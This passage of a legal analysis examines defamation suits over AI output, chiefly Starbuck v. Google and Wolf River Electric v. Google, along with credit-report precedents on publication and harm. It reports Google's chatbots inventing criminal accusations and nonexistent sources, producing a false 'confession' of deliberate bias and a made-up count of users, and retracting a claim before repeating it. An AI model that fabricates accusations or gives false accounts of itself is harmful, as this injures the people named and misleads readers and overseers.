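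## Starbuck v. Google, where the readers have not been identified

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. Google assumed for its motion to dismiss that an AI output can be defamatory. Instead of using the drafting-tool argument, it argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the answers. The only reader in *Walters* was named and gave a long deposition, whereas Starbuck describes two readers without naming them and refers in general terms to his children and colleagues. He also relies on text from Google's chatbot stating that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. In *Starbuck v. Google*, Adams (2026) held in July that these allegations were enough for the case to continue, but she did not decide that anyone had actually read the answers.

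### Two lawsuits and two years of complaints

Starbuck, a Tennessee filmmaker, is known for social media campaigns against diversity programmes at large companies. He sued Meta first, in April 2025. In *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), he alleged that the company's AI could falsely tell anyone who asked about him that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The two sides settled that August, so no judge ruled on whether Meta had published anything. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports that the settlement gave Starbuck influence over how Meta handles political bias in its AI.

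The dispute with Google began earlier, in December 2023. According to the complaint, *Starbuck v. Google* (2025), Starbuck learned that month that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and inventing articles as sources. Bard also produced arguments for executing him. He complained on X the same day, tagging Google's chief executive. A Google employee asked him to email her the details, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck posted on X again that month. His lawyers sent Google letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and he alleges that its legal support team confirmed receiving them.

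He sued over 22 outputs, all produced after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Many describe accusations of sexual assault, including assaults on minors. Four place him at the Capitol riot, though he was in Tennessee that day. Another describes him shooting a man in the leg over a parking space and pleading guilty to a reduced charge. Google's chatbots cited articles that do not exist, sometimes under the names of real journalists. Google has not argued that any of the 22 statements is true.

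Bard's answers are only background to the claim. Most of the August outputs came from a chatbot called Gemma, and most of the later ones came from Gemini, Bard's successor. However, a Google spokesperson responded that most of the allegations concerned Bard hallucinations the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. Claims Journal also described the case as about Bard.

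Google's argument about how the answers were produced is stronger. The spokesperson added that a creative enough user can get a chatbot to say something misleading. Google's motion blamed "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations", according to techyes' *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*. Mind Matters' *Does It Matter WHY a Chatbot Slanders You?* (2025) complains that Google is blaming users' questions and software it can't fix.

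Both sides can use Starbuck's complaint. On 21 August someone asked only whether he had been accused of sexual assault, a question any curious person might type, and Gemma's answer described a made-up accuser who had filed a police report. Other accusations came after leading questions, such as how many victims he had. Fifteen of the 22 outputs date from the eight days beginning 14 August, two days after the second legal letter, which looks more like an investigation than ordinary curiosity. Starbuck indicates who typed the questions for these outputs only once, when he attributes some queries on 15 August to an unnamed "third party". If that person was working for him, the problems of agency and consent from the mattress litigation would also arise here.

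### Pleading publication without names

A motion to dismiss tests a complaint before the parties have gathered evidence. In Delaware, a complaint survives if success is reasonably conceivable, which Adams explains as possible, even if not probable. Federal courts apply a stricter standard, requiring a claim to be plausible. Google argued that Delaware also holds defamation plaintiffs to a stricter standard than other plaintiffs, citing state decisions that had borrowed a federal appeals court's advice to "weed out" weak libel suits early. Adams traced the citations and found that no Delaware court had definitively raised the standard. The summary of *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026), a discussion recorded six days after the ruling, calls the state's pleading rules "unusually permissive".

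Starbuck alleges that in 2025 a woman told him she had an "embarrassing question" and asked whether all those women had really accused him. Her mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes, and one member had pulled up a biography from Google's AI that mentioned assault allegations. He also alleges that, on another occasion, a stranger said he had read on Google AI that Starbuck was part of the Capitol riot, and that he believed it.

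These readers would help a plaintiff much more than Frederick Riehl helped Walters. Nothing in the complaint suggests that either of them knew the truth, and the mothers' group had a decision to make about Starbuck. He says he told the woman the allegations were false and showed her on his phone that other chatbots did not produce them. But she was only one member of the group, and someone else had looked up the biography.

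His children and colleagues should be easier to find, but they know him, so they are less likely to have believed the accusations. The complaint doesn't explain how they came to see the answers either. If Starbuck showed them the answers, Google could argue that he, rather than Google, communicated them.

Google relied on *Schweitzer v. LCR Capital Partners*, a 2020 Delaware decision against a plaintiff who had not indicated, even generally, who received the statement. Adams found Starbuck's allegations more specific. She knew of no controlling case that required him to name the two people, and earlier courts had accepted descriptions as general as "members of the community". She held that the two people's conversations with Starbuck were enough to plead publication of whatever statements they had received.

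She also thought Google's position would be unworkable for mass publication, because a plaintiff would have to describe how thousands or millions of people came to read something. She cited *Fernandez v. RentGrow*, a federal decision noting that courts presume an article in a circulated periodical has had readers. The comparison is not very close, since everyone who buys a newspaper gets the same article. Google's chief executive said in 2025 that the Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly users, but that does not show that any of them asked about Starbuck.

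### The chatbot's count of its own readers

The two strangers are evidence of readers for only some of the 22 outputs. The woman asked about sexual misconduct and the man's belief was about the riot, so neither conversation suggests that anyone read about the shooting. Adams relied on the 2,843,917 users to cover the remaining outputs.

Gemini generated the figure of "approximately 2,843,917 unique users" for the audience of its falsehoods about Starbuck. Google objected that Starbuck spends most of the complaint arguing that Google's AI routinely misrepresents the truth about him, but asks the court to believe the AI on this point.

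Adams answered that Google was essentially asking her to infer that the AI's statements were never true, but on a motion to dismiss she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. She found it at least possible that the system tracks which users receive its answers, that it had counted them correctly, and that Starbuck had not manipulated it into producing the figure.

The judge reasoned that if 2.8 million people had received something false about Starbuck, he was not the only person receiving falsehoods. The 22 outputs were actionable only if somebody had received them, and that could have been Starbuck alone or some of the 2.8 million. Because she had to make reasonable inferences in his favour, she inferred that at least some of those users had received the outputs. Starbuck could identify those users later.

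Her reasoning fits Delaware's standard, but the number is probably worthless as evidence. Google only needs to show that its AI gets this kind of statement wrong, not that all its output is false. A language model cannot count other people's conversations unless the company has connected it to usage records. The figure is called "approximate" but is exact to the last digit, which makes it look a lot like the invented articles. Starbuck's complaint includes a similar example from 2023, when Bard produced text stating that Google had acknowledged its errors and apologised to him. He alleges that Google had done neither.

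Even an accurate count would not show how many people read these 22 outputs. The count came from Gemini, while most of the August outputs came from Gemma. The complaint appears to date Gemini's statement to 9 September 2025, which would exclude readers of the four October outputs, although elsewhere Starbuck treats the figure as current on the day he sued. A chatbot's answers also vary between sessions, so millions of people could have received false accusations about Starbuck without anyone else seeing one of these 22.

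### Why *Walters* did not end the case

Google argued that *Walters* set a two-part test of whether a reasonable reader could have been misled and whether the actual reader believed the statement. Google said Starbuck had not described the readers well enough to pass either part.

Adams rejected the part about belief because Delaware law does not require the recipient to believe the statement. It does require the recipient to understand that the statement is defamatory, but a 2024 decision, *Feldman v. Marks*, treats this as a question of whether a third party "would understand" it that way. Under this rule, Riehl's disbelief would not by itself have defeated a claim in Delaware.

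She added that the two people who approached Starbuck seem not to have dismissed what they read, because they asked him whether it was true. Adams counted their questions in Starbuck's favor, although Judge Cason had counted a reader's need to check the accusation in OpenAI's favor.

The two rulings on whether a reasonable reader could have been misled differ mainly in timing. Cason ruled at summary judgment, with chat logs, depositions and unrebutted expert testimony about OpenAI's warnings. Adams had only a complaint, which did not mention warnings. Google asked her to take judicial notice of its disclaimers, meaning to accept their contents without proof. She declined because she could not tell which warnings, if any, Google had shown to the people who received answers about Starbuck. Google can still raise the disclaimers again with evidence, and they may prove as prominent as OpenAI's.

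### Notice as evidence of actual malice

Both sides agreed, for purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. When the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must also show that the people in it who were responsible for the publication had that state of mind. This requirement is awkward to apply to a chatbot, since nobody at Google reviewed the answers before users saw them.

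Prior notice could help Starbuck prove actual malice. Walters failed to prove actual malice by OpenAI partly because nobody at the company knew about the accusation before Riehl saw it. Starbuck alleges that he repeatedly notified Google and that it did nothing. Adams noted that a refusal to retract a false statement can support an inference of actual malice, as can evidence that a defendant knew of or suspected an error and would not acknowledge it.

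Starbuck's best evidence is the two legal letters, but neither side gave the court copies, so Adams did not know which statements the letters described. Google argued that this was fatal. Adams thought it possible that the letters described the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for policing the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but did not.

A letter of 12 August can't have quoted an answer that Gemma generated on 14 August, so at most the letters described earlier versions of the same accusations. Their value to Starbuck depends on how specific they were. If they described Google's AI repeatedly inventing sexual assault allegations against him, the people who read them had good reason to expect that the next such allegation would be false too, even if it named a different accuser. If the complaints were only about Richard Spencer, Google would have learned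 very little from them about an invented shooting in Nashville.

Google also argued that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams was not convinced that the legal department has no responsibility for policing AI output, because running such a product is a team effort. She also refused to assume that the two strangers had read their answers before the letters arrived. Starbuck gives only the year of each conversation, so Google may well turn out to be right about the timing.

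The X posts are weaker evidence because they were about Bard, and about statements that Starbuck has not sued over. Adams still treated them as relevant because Google had combined Bard with Gemini, so the two might share what she called a "defamatory design". The posts show that Google had heard of the general problem, but most of the 22 outputs came about eighteen months later, from a different chatbot.

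In the Volokh Conspiracy post *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), Eugene Volokh took a similar view of the notices. He wrote that if Starbuck can prove Google continued publishing the falsehoods after its executives and lawyers knew about them, that might be enough to show actual malice. But he added that the readers must be people the answers might have deceived, not people who already knew about the hallucinations and were investigating them further. This condition could exclude much of what happened in those eight days in August.

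Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding rule that required Starbuck to explain this in a complaint. The question will matter more at trial, because a company that tries and fails to stop a false answer is in a different position from one that ignores a warning about it.

### The chatbot's "confession"

Starbuck's most unusual evidence of actual malice is more text from Gemini. In response to prompts, it generated text attributing its false statements about him to "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with politically. According to later output, the executives had wanted to silence a critic, and Gemini was disclosing this to expose them.

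Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced the confession, but Adams would not assume so. She wrote that the AI could possibly have reviewed its own programming, found that Google designed it to defame people like Starbuck, and reported this accurately. "Sensational as that theory may be", she would not disregard it before discovery. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary for AEI, puts the word "sensational" in quotation marks when describing this way of proving actual malice.

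In The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh called the chatbot's supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubted that they are evidence of the facts or the law. He also pointed out that actual malice concerns what Google itself knew, not what its AI produced.

Volokh seems clearly right that the confession deserves little weight. Human writing includes many stories about whistleblowers and corporate cover-ups, so if a user keeps asking a model trained on it why it is lying about him, a story of that kind is a likely continuation. Nothing in the complaint suggests that Gemini had access to records of what Google's executives wanted. Gemma's output that Google would probably be legally responsible for defaming Starbuck has the same problem, and Gemma had just invented sexual assault accusations against him.

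The text is still evidence that the chatbot generated it. On 14 August Gemma produced a retraction of its sexual abuse claims, including the words "I fabricated that information", and then produced more accusations. A plaintiff could use that sequence to argue that a correction in one conversation does not carry over to the next. But the text does not show what anyone at Google knew, unless someone there read it.

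Adams did not need the confession to be true. She also relied on the notices and the invented sources, since courts have treated fabrication as possible evidence of actual malice. That inference needs some care with a chatbot, because a reporter who makes up a source knows it is fake, while a model can produce a fake citation without anyone at the company knowing. If invented sources were enough by themselves, nearly every hallucination with a citation would count as actual malice.

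### Damages without a lost job or customer

Google also argued that Starbuck had not alleged any real injury. He had sued for defamation per se, which in Delaware does not require proof of a specific financial loss. Google said Tennessee law should apply instead, because Tennessee does not allow presumed damages.

Adams did not choose between the two states' laws because Starbuck's allegations of emotional distress were enough under either. She relied on *West v. Media General Convergence*, a 2001 Tennessee Supreme Court decision under which a plaintiff can recover for humiliation or emotional distress without out-of-pocket losses. Starbuck alleged that he wonders whether people he meets while walking his baby in the park secretly believe the accusations, and that he fears someone will attack his family. He had received death threats before, and the assassination of the commentator Charlie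 Kirk in September 2025 made the fear worse.

This helps a plaintiff whose readers are hard to find, since he may be able to recover for his own distress without showing that anyone cancelled a contract or stopped speaking to him. He must still prove publication, and Google can argue that Starbuck's fears come mostly from the threats he already faced as an activist. Still, Starbuck is better placed than Walters, who testified that he was not claiming to have been harmed.

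Starbuck estimates his damages at more than $15 million and also wants an injunction to stop Google's AI from repeating any statement that the court finds defamatory. Google filed its motion in November 2025. A month earlier, according to techyes, The Wall Street Journal had noted that no US court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

### Finding the readers

By early December 2026 there appeared to be no reports of an appeal, a settlement or a ruling on discovery. If the case continues, Starbuck will need evidence for what Adams inferred in his favor. She warned that proving third parties received the outputs "may prove challenging". His lawyer told her at the hearing that the two strangers would have to give their names and testify, and that this was "probably our problem at that stage".

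If Starbuck finds the readers, the lawyers will want to know what they asked, which Google product they used and when, and what warnings appeared on the screen. The member of the mothers' group who pulled up the biography would be a better witness than the woman who asked him about it, who may only have heard about the answer. A screenshot or saved chat would be better still. Without one, a witness who remembers that "Google AI" put Starbuck at the riot would have trouble linking that memory to an output from a particular day in August.

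If Google kept its logs, a search for Starbuck's name in prompts and answers might show how many accounts had received each accusation, and which of them belonged to Starbuck, his lawyers or people working for them. It would also show whether the accusations followed neutral or leading questions. A log proves only that Google sent an answer, but a user who then typed "when did this happen?" had almost certainly read it.

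The same search would test Gemini's figure of 2,843,917. Starbuck does not need nearly that many readers, because each statement is published once one outside person reads it. But if the logs showed that only he and his legal team had received most of the 22 outputs, much of his case would depend on the two strangers.

Another suit against Google shows how a plaintiff can deal with the problem earlier. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, sued in Illinois over AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries in Google's search results. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that one summary described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026 a federal judge let part of the case proceed, treating whether Google had displayed a disclaimer as a factual dispute. Adams had also left the disclaimers for later, so Delaware's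 lenient rules don't fully explain her decision on that point.

Keene's amended complaint, filed that October, names people who he says saw the same or similar results. He also alleges that he complained to Google several times from May 2025, that Google apologised to him privately for an unknown error, and that false summaries were still appearing in September 2026. Naming readers gives his lawyers witnesses to call, which Starbuck's lawyers do not yet have. But a witness who saw a "similar" result may have seen different words, and Keene will have to show that those words were defamatory too.

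## Wolf River Electric v. Google, where customers are said to have acted on the answer

James Keene can name people who saw false summaries about him, but Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Isanti, Minnesota, says it lost customers because of such summaries. It sued Google in state court in March 2025, and that June it estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million. If it can prove even one of the cancellations, it will have shown that a reader acted on a false answer and caused a measurable financial loss, which neither Walters nor Starbuck has offered a court.

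### A lawsuit against other companies

According to Wolf River Electric's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), employees noticed around 2 September 2024 that a Google search about the company brought up a false AI Overview, the kind of summary Keene is suing over. It began "According to recent news reports" and described a current lawsuit in which the Minnesota attorney general was supposedly accusing Wolf River of "tricking homeowners into signing binding contracts with hidden fees". Wolf River says the attorney general has never sued it.

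The attorney general, Keith Ellison, had sued other solar businesses. In April 2022 he sued a group of sales companies and lenders, and in March 2024 he sued four lenders over hidden fees totaling $35 million. Google's software seems to have wrongly linked Wolf River to these cases, much as Bing linked Jeffery Battle to another man's conviction, though here the names were not similar.

The details varied by search. One summary dated the lawsuit to 2022, while another dated it to March 2024 and listed Wolf River among the lenders, although the company does not lend money. A third mentioned settlements that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. One advised readers who felt misled to contact the attorney general's office, and Wolf River says several customers filed complaints there.

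### What a cancelled contract can prove

A defamation plaintiff does not have to show that anyone relied on the false statement. But a customer who cancels and gives the statement as the reason provides evidence of publication, defamatory meaning and harm. A lost sale is also a specific loss, so the plaintiff can seek compensation for it without relying on presumed damages. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Eugene Volokh called the case "considerably stronger" than some earlier ones because Wolf River appears to have evidence of such losses and does not appear to be a public figure.

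The complaint describes four lost deals, all from nine days in March 2025:

| Date | What the customer reportedly said | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Lawsuits came up when he "Googled" the company | $39,680 |
| 4 March | Online research showed that the attorney general was suing it | $26,400 (a proposal, never signed) |
| 5 March | Google's publications about a lawsuit were a concern | $150,000 |
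| 11 March | A non-profit was "pulling the plug" because of "several lawsuits in the last year" | $174,044 |

The four deals add up to about $390,000, less than 2 percent of the $24.7 million that Wolf River told Google it had lost in 2024. None of the deals took place in that year. To prove the larger figure, Wolf River will need many more customers like these, or an expert who can separate the effect of the summaries from everything else that affects solar sales. Google launched AI Overviews only in May 2024, so they can't explain any losses from earlier that year.

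The contract prices also overstate the loss. Wolf River never had to buy or install the 104 solar panels in the $150,000 order, so it lost only the profit on that contract.

### From a search to a cancellation

Even if Wolf River had to prove only that the $150,000 customer left because of a summary, its lawyers would need to know what the customer had typed, because different searches produced summaries that described different lawsuits. The complaint does not give the search, but the customer's browser history or Google's records might.

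They would then have to show which summary appeared. The complaint describes the customer's concerns in almost exactly the words of the summary that Wolf River's employees had found. If the customer used those words, they are strong evidence that the customer saw that summary, but Wolf River's lawyer may have supplied them when drafting the complaint. On the same day, a customer sent a sales representative a screenshot of one of the summaries, but the complaint does not make clear whether this was the customer with the $150,000 contract.

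It is harder to establish that the customer believed the accusation. Wolf River's chief executive told the customer it was false, and the customer left anyway. The customer may have assumed that a company in trouble would deny it, or may have been unsure and decided not to risk $150,000. Either way, Wolf River would have lost the sale because of the accusation. But PPC Land quotes Judge Cason's ruling in *Walters* that a statement is not defamatory if its reader does not subjectively believe it. If a Minnesota court took the same view, Google's lawyers would have good reason to ask the customer how convinced they had been.

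Wolf River must also show that the customer would otherwise have stayed. People back out of large purchases for many reasons, including price and financing. The summaries also mixed the false claim about a lawsuit with other complaints, such as roof damage during installation, and at least one customer had posted a similar complaint online. A customer put off by the roof damage might have left even without reading about a lawsuit.

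The evidence for the other deals has gaps too. The customer of 3 March could have been looking at ordinary links about real lawsuits against other solar companies. The non-profit's phrase "several lawsuits in the last year" does not match any summary that Wolf River Electric quotes, and the complaint does not say where the organisation heard about the lawsuits.

A customer could have heard secondhand that the attorney general was suing Wolf River. A Reddit user wrote this in February 2025, and the company's chief executive, Vladimir Marchenko, says competitors used the accusation to put off potential clients. Google might still be responsible for repetition it could have foreseen, but Wolf River would have to trace the story back to a Google summary. Some of Wolf River's evidence that the story spread is weak. It cites another Reddit user's remark about "major red flags", but the full comment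 was about a job interview with the company.

Most of these gaps are in the evidence, and a customer's testimony could fill them. Wolf River has contract numbers for three of the four deals, so it should be able to find the witnesses.

### A summary nobody asked for

Someone who looks up a solar installer on Google sees an AI-generated summary above the search results without having chosen to use a chatbot. That person has less reason to be wary than Frederick Riehl, who chose to open ChatGPT and kept asking it questions. OpenAI's drafting-tool argument is also weaker here, since a person searching for a company is not drafting anything.

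The searches that produced the summaries Wolf River Electric quotes all mentioned a lawsuit in some form, which could make them look like leading questions. But according to the company, people who typed its name saw Google autocomplete suggestions such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit update today", and choosing one brought up a summary that confirmed the lawsuit.

Google says its autocomplete predictions reflect real searches. Wolf River can use this as indirect evidence that other people had searched for the lawsuit, though some of those searches may have come from its own staff.

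Four Wolf River executives joined the suit in May 2025, and at least one of them, the finance chief, may have a harder case. A search supporting his claim combined his name and Wolf River's with "mn attorney general solar" and the name of another solar company, which few customers would type. Someone ran the search a week before the executives filed their claims, so it looks more like the later secret-shopper visits in the mattress litigation than an ordinary customer's research. The search also doesn't show that anyone outside the company saw the answer.

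A Munich court has distinguished AI Overviews from ordinary search results. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, the court found that Google did more than list links when its summary falsely connected two publishers with fraud. Google plans to appeal, according to *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026).

### Real links that do not support the claim

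The summary that employees found in September 2024 cited four pages: a *Star Tribune* article about hidden solar fees, a customer review on Angie's List, the attorney general's 2022 press release and a local radio station's story about the same case. Wolf River Electric says that none of the pages reported a lawsuit against it, and that the press release and the radio story did not mention the company.

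The linked pages were real, unlike the articles described in Starbuck's complaint, and this probably made the summary more convincing. Anyone glancing at the list would see a government press release about suing solar companies. To discover the mistake, they would have to open it and look for Wolf River's name, which many people wouldn't do. PPC Land reports that the share of Google searches ending without a click rose from 56 to 69 percent after AI Overviews launched. But that figure covers every kind of search, and someone about to spend $150,000 may check more carefully than someone making a routine search.

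Google can argue that the links help readers catch errors. Bot Mutiny reports that Google described AI Overviews in Keene's case as starting points for research. Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026) that the company also told a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe the summaries conveyed facts, given the disclaimers.

That is hard to reconcile with a summary that begins "According to recent news reports" and links to the attorney general's website. A reader would naturally assume the research had already been done. Wolf River adds that users had to click "Show more" to see any warning, so disclaimers may help Google less than they helped OpenAI in *Walters*.

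### A lower standard of fault

The Illinois court is treating Keene as a limited public figure, so he must prove actual malice. Wolf River will probably need to prove only negligence, at least for losses it can document. Google could argue that Wolf River is a public figure too, since it is Minnesota's largest solar contractor and publicly urged legislators to reject two bills in February 2025. Cason defined the subject of Walters's public role broadly, and another judge might do the same here. But campaigning on energy policy is quite different from inviting public debate about one's own sales contracts.

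Wolf River told Google that it was entitled to presumed damages on top of its actual losses. Presumed damages may still require proof of actual malice, because a court would probably treat a government lawsuit over consumer fraud as a matter of public concern.

The links could help Wolf River prove negligence. Wolf River can point out that Google could take the fairly simple precaution of checking that the pages it cites mention a company before telling users that the company is being sued. This would have caught two of the four sources in the first summary. An expert would still have to show that such a check is practical at Google's scale, and Google would presumably present evidence about the checks it already runs.

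What Google knew before the lawsuit is less clear. Unlike Starbuck and Keene, Wolf River does not say in its complaint that it reported the false statements to Google during the six months between finding them and suing. A negligence claim does not require such notice. However, Google has pleaded that Wolf River failed to limit its own losses, and if the company did wait, a jury might ask why.

Google certainly knew of the problem by March 2025. It said in a statement that it "acted quickly to fix" the problem after learning of it. But PPC Land reports that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still brought up the nonexistent lawsuit on 11 November 2025. Google may have corrected the answers to some searches and missed others, which would be easy to do when each search can produce a new version of the accusation.

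### The move to federal court and back

Much of the case's first year was spent deciding which court should hear it. US federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states if more than $75,000 is at stake. A defendant who wants to move such a case from state to federal court has thirty days to do so after learning that it qualifies. Volokh notes that large companies are thought to prefer federal court, partly to avoid bias in favour of a local plaintiff and partly because federal judges are reputed to dismiss more cases.

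Wolf River's complaint asked for more than $50,000 on each defamation claim, which did not settle whether the case qualified for federal court. But the company served the complaint on 14 March 2025 with a letter putting its losses at $24.7 million. Google did not file to move the case until 9 June, six days after Wolf River disclosed a much larger estimate. Google argued that it was still in time, citing an appeals court decision that a letter recommending a $6.5 million settlement was too indefinite to start the filing period.

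Judge Jeffrey Bryan disagreed on 9 January 2026. In the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, he wrote that Wolf River had given an exact loss in its letter and blamed Google for it, so Google had missed the deadline by almost two months. He sent the case back to the Minnesota court without ruling on the summaries.

In its short answer to the complaint in April 2025, Google denied that its statements had cost Wolf River any revenue, and said it did not know enough to admit or deny the individual lost deals. It also invoked the First Amendment and Section 230. It did not specifically argue that a summary shown to one user is not a publication. But it denied the allegations generally, so it has not conceded the point and Wolf River still has to prove publication. The argument would still be difficult to make against a plaintiff whose customer sent it a screenshot.

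No ruling on the merits appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and there may never be one. Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University quoted by PPC Land, expects AI companies to settle defamation cases in which they look vulnerable. A verdict against one of them could encourage many other people to sue.

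## Credit report cases on false records that few people or nobody read

Wolf River can call as witnesses customers who told it what they had seen online. Someone who discovers that a chatbot will produce a false accusation about them usually has no such witness. The closest American precedents concern credit agencies and tenant-screening companies, whose files have long contained false statements that few or none of their customers read.

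### A terrorist alert in 8,185 files

In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big US credit agencies, began offering businesses an extra check on their customers. Software compared each customer's name with a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals kept by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). American companies generally may not deal with anyone on the list. If the first and last names matched, TransUnion put an alert on the credit report. The software compared only names, not birth dates or other details, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people.

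Sergio Ramirez found out about his alert in February 2011, when he tried to buy a car in California. The salesman ran a credit check and refused to sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought the car instead. Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. A plaintiff can recover $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving a loss, plus punitive damages. Ramirez represented a class of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. An appeals court cut the total from more than $60 million to about $40 million.

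Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 of these people to potential creditors during the seven months that defined the class. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but no creditor had received it in that period. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that only the 1,853 could sue in federal court over the alerts.

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm, even if an act of Congress allows the lawsuit. A harm that is neither physical nor financial generally counts if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognised. The justices compared the harm in this case to defamation. TransUnion objected that its reports called people only a "potential match", which was literally true, but the majority thought that being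 labelled a potential terrorist was close enough to being labelled a terrorist.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared the other 6,332 files to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer and never sends. Such a letter harms nobody, however insulting it is. The plaintiffs replied that TransUnion's employees and the firms that printed its mailings had handled the information. Kavanaugh answered that they had raised this point too late and had no evidence that anyone had read the alerts rather than merely processed them. He cited Cardozo's opinion about the stenographer.

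The plaintiffs also argued that the alerts had put them at risk, because TransUnion might have sent out their reports at any time. Kavanaugh imagined a woman who gets home safely while a reckless driver swerves across the road a quarter of a mile behind her. She can't claim damages for a crash that never happened. A person can ask for an injunction, a court order to prevent harm, if the risk is imminent and substantial enough, but the risk alone does not support damages. The majority left open whether someone who knows about such a risk could sue over the distress it causes. The 6,332 had not shown that they knew about the alerts.

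### What the dissenters thought

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by three colleagues, argued that for centuries people had been able to sue simply because their own legal rights were violated. He noted that TransUnion had sent out alerts on nearly 25 percent of the class in seven months, and asked what percentage would be enough if that was not. Justice Elena Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one.

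Kagan's question shows a weakness in the drawer comparison, since people don't usually keep private letters for sale. But the majority's rule on damages applies even if the risk is not small. If TransUnion had sent someone's report to a lender, that person could sue over that report.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty was proof. They wanted damages for 46 months, but the agreed figures covered only seven, so some of the 6,332 very likely had an alert sent out at another time. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "a serious argument" but rejected it, partly because the plaintiffs' lawyers could have contacted those people to try to find out.

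Thomas also noted that the ruling bars such claims only in federal court. State courts do not have to follow Article III, even when they hear claims under federal law, so TransUnion might face the same kind of class action there. The Walters, Starbuck and Wolf River cases all are or were in state court. A defamation claim over an answer nobody had read would still fail there, because publication is part of the claim. The plaintiff would need a statute that grants a right to accuracy, as the one on credit reports does.

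### When the recipient does not read the report

Nobody in Ramirez's case asked whether the businesses that received the 1,853 reports had read the alerts. That question came up after Marco Fernandez returned from a US Navy deployment in 2018 and applied to rent an apartment in Maryland. The screening company RentGrow sent the landlord a report listing "1 possible match in OFAC name search". Its last section identified the match as a man from Mexico, seven years older than Fernandez, with links to a drug trafficking organisation.

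The property manager who reviewed the report testified that she was not sure what OFAC was and did not know if she had ever looked at that section of any report. The landlord did reject Fernandez at first, but because of criminal records that belonged to someone else. It approved him two days later, after he explained the mistake.

The trial judge held that delivering the report was enough to harm Fernandez, and added that the manager might have seen the alert and forgotten it. In *Fernandez v. RentGrow, Inc* (Rushing, 2024), a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, disagreed. The panel held that a third party must have read the false information and understood why it was damaging, or otherwise considered it. If the manager had done so, the injury to Fernandez's reputation would have been a concrete harm by itself, whether or not he lost the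 apartment.

The words "otherwise considered" could matter for AI. Rushing explained that the alert might have harmed Fernandez without anyone reading it if it had counted against him in an assessment that the landlord used. This had not happened, because RentGrow's recommendation to accept or reject an applicant ignored OFAC matches. Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants, and the model wrongly writes in its working notes that one of them has a criminal conviction and ranks that person lower as a result. The recruiter sees only the ranking. Under Rushing's reasoning, the applicant may well have suffered a concrete harm, but a defamation claim would still be difficult because no human read the accusation.

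Adams borrowed the presumption of readership from *Fernandez*, and Rushing had taken it from a 1919 Louisiana case. It applies once a newspaper goes into circulation. When a business requests and pays for a credit report, a court may infer that someone there looked at it, but evidence can defeat that inference, as the manager's testimony shows. Making a record available is not enough. Rushing cited a New York case about a mortgage that public records wrongly showed as unpaid. Anyone could have inspected the record at the county clerk's office, but as far as the court knew, nobody had.

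Judge Paul Niemeyer agreed with the result in *Fernandez* but called it "a close call". The decision may still help Google against Starbuck, because a reasonable inference also supported Fernandez's case until somebody questioned the manager.

It should usually be easier to infer that someone read a chatbot's answer than that someone read a tenant report, because the user asked the question and the answer is often only a few paragraphs long. A forty-page report that an AI agent compiles is closer to what RentGrow sent, because the accusation could be in a section that the user skipped.

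### Five subscribers and $350,000

In *Greenmoss*, the precedent Walters cited when he asked for presumed damages, the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet falsely reported that Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont construction company, had filed for bankruptcy. It was a former employee who had filed, according to the court archive Oyez. Greenmoss learned of the report when it asked its bank for more financing. Dun & Bradstreet sent a correction to the five subscribers who had received the report but refused to tell Greenmoss who they were.

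Quimbee's case summary *Greenmoss Builders, Inc. v. Dun & Bradstreet, Inc* traces the error to a 17-year-old high school student the agency employed to review bankruptcy filings. According to the summary, the bank eventually ended Greenmoss's credit. A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensatory and $300,000 in punitive damages.

The award was vulnerable because the U.S. Supreme Court had required plaintiffs in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) to prove actual malice to receive presumed or punitive damages, and the trial judge had not properly explained that standard to the jury. In *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), five justices let the award stand anyway, mainly because the report was not about a matter of public concern. Stern (2000) writes in *Private Concerns of Private Plaintiffs* that such a finding drastically lowers the level of fault a plaintiff must show to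 recover these damages.

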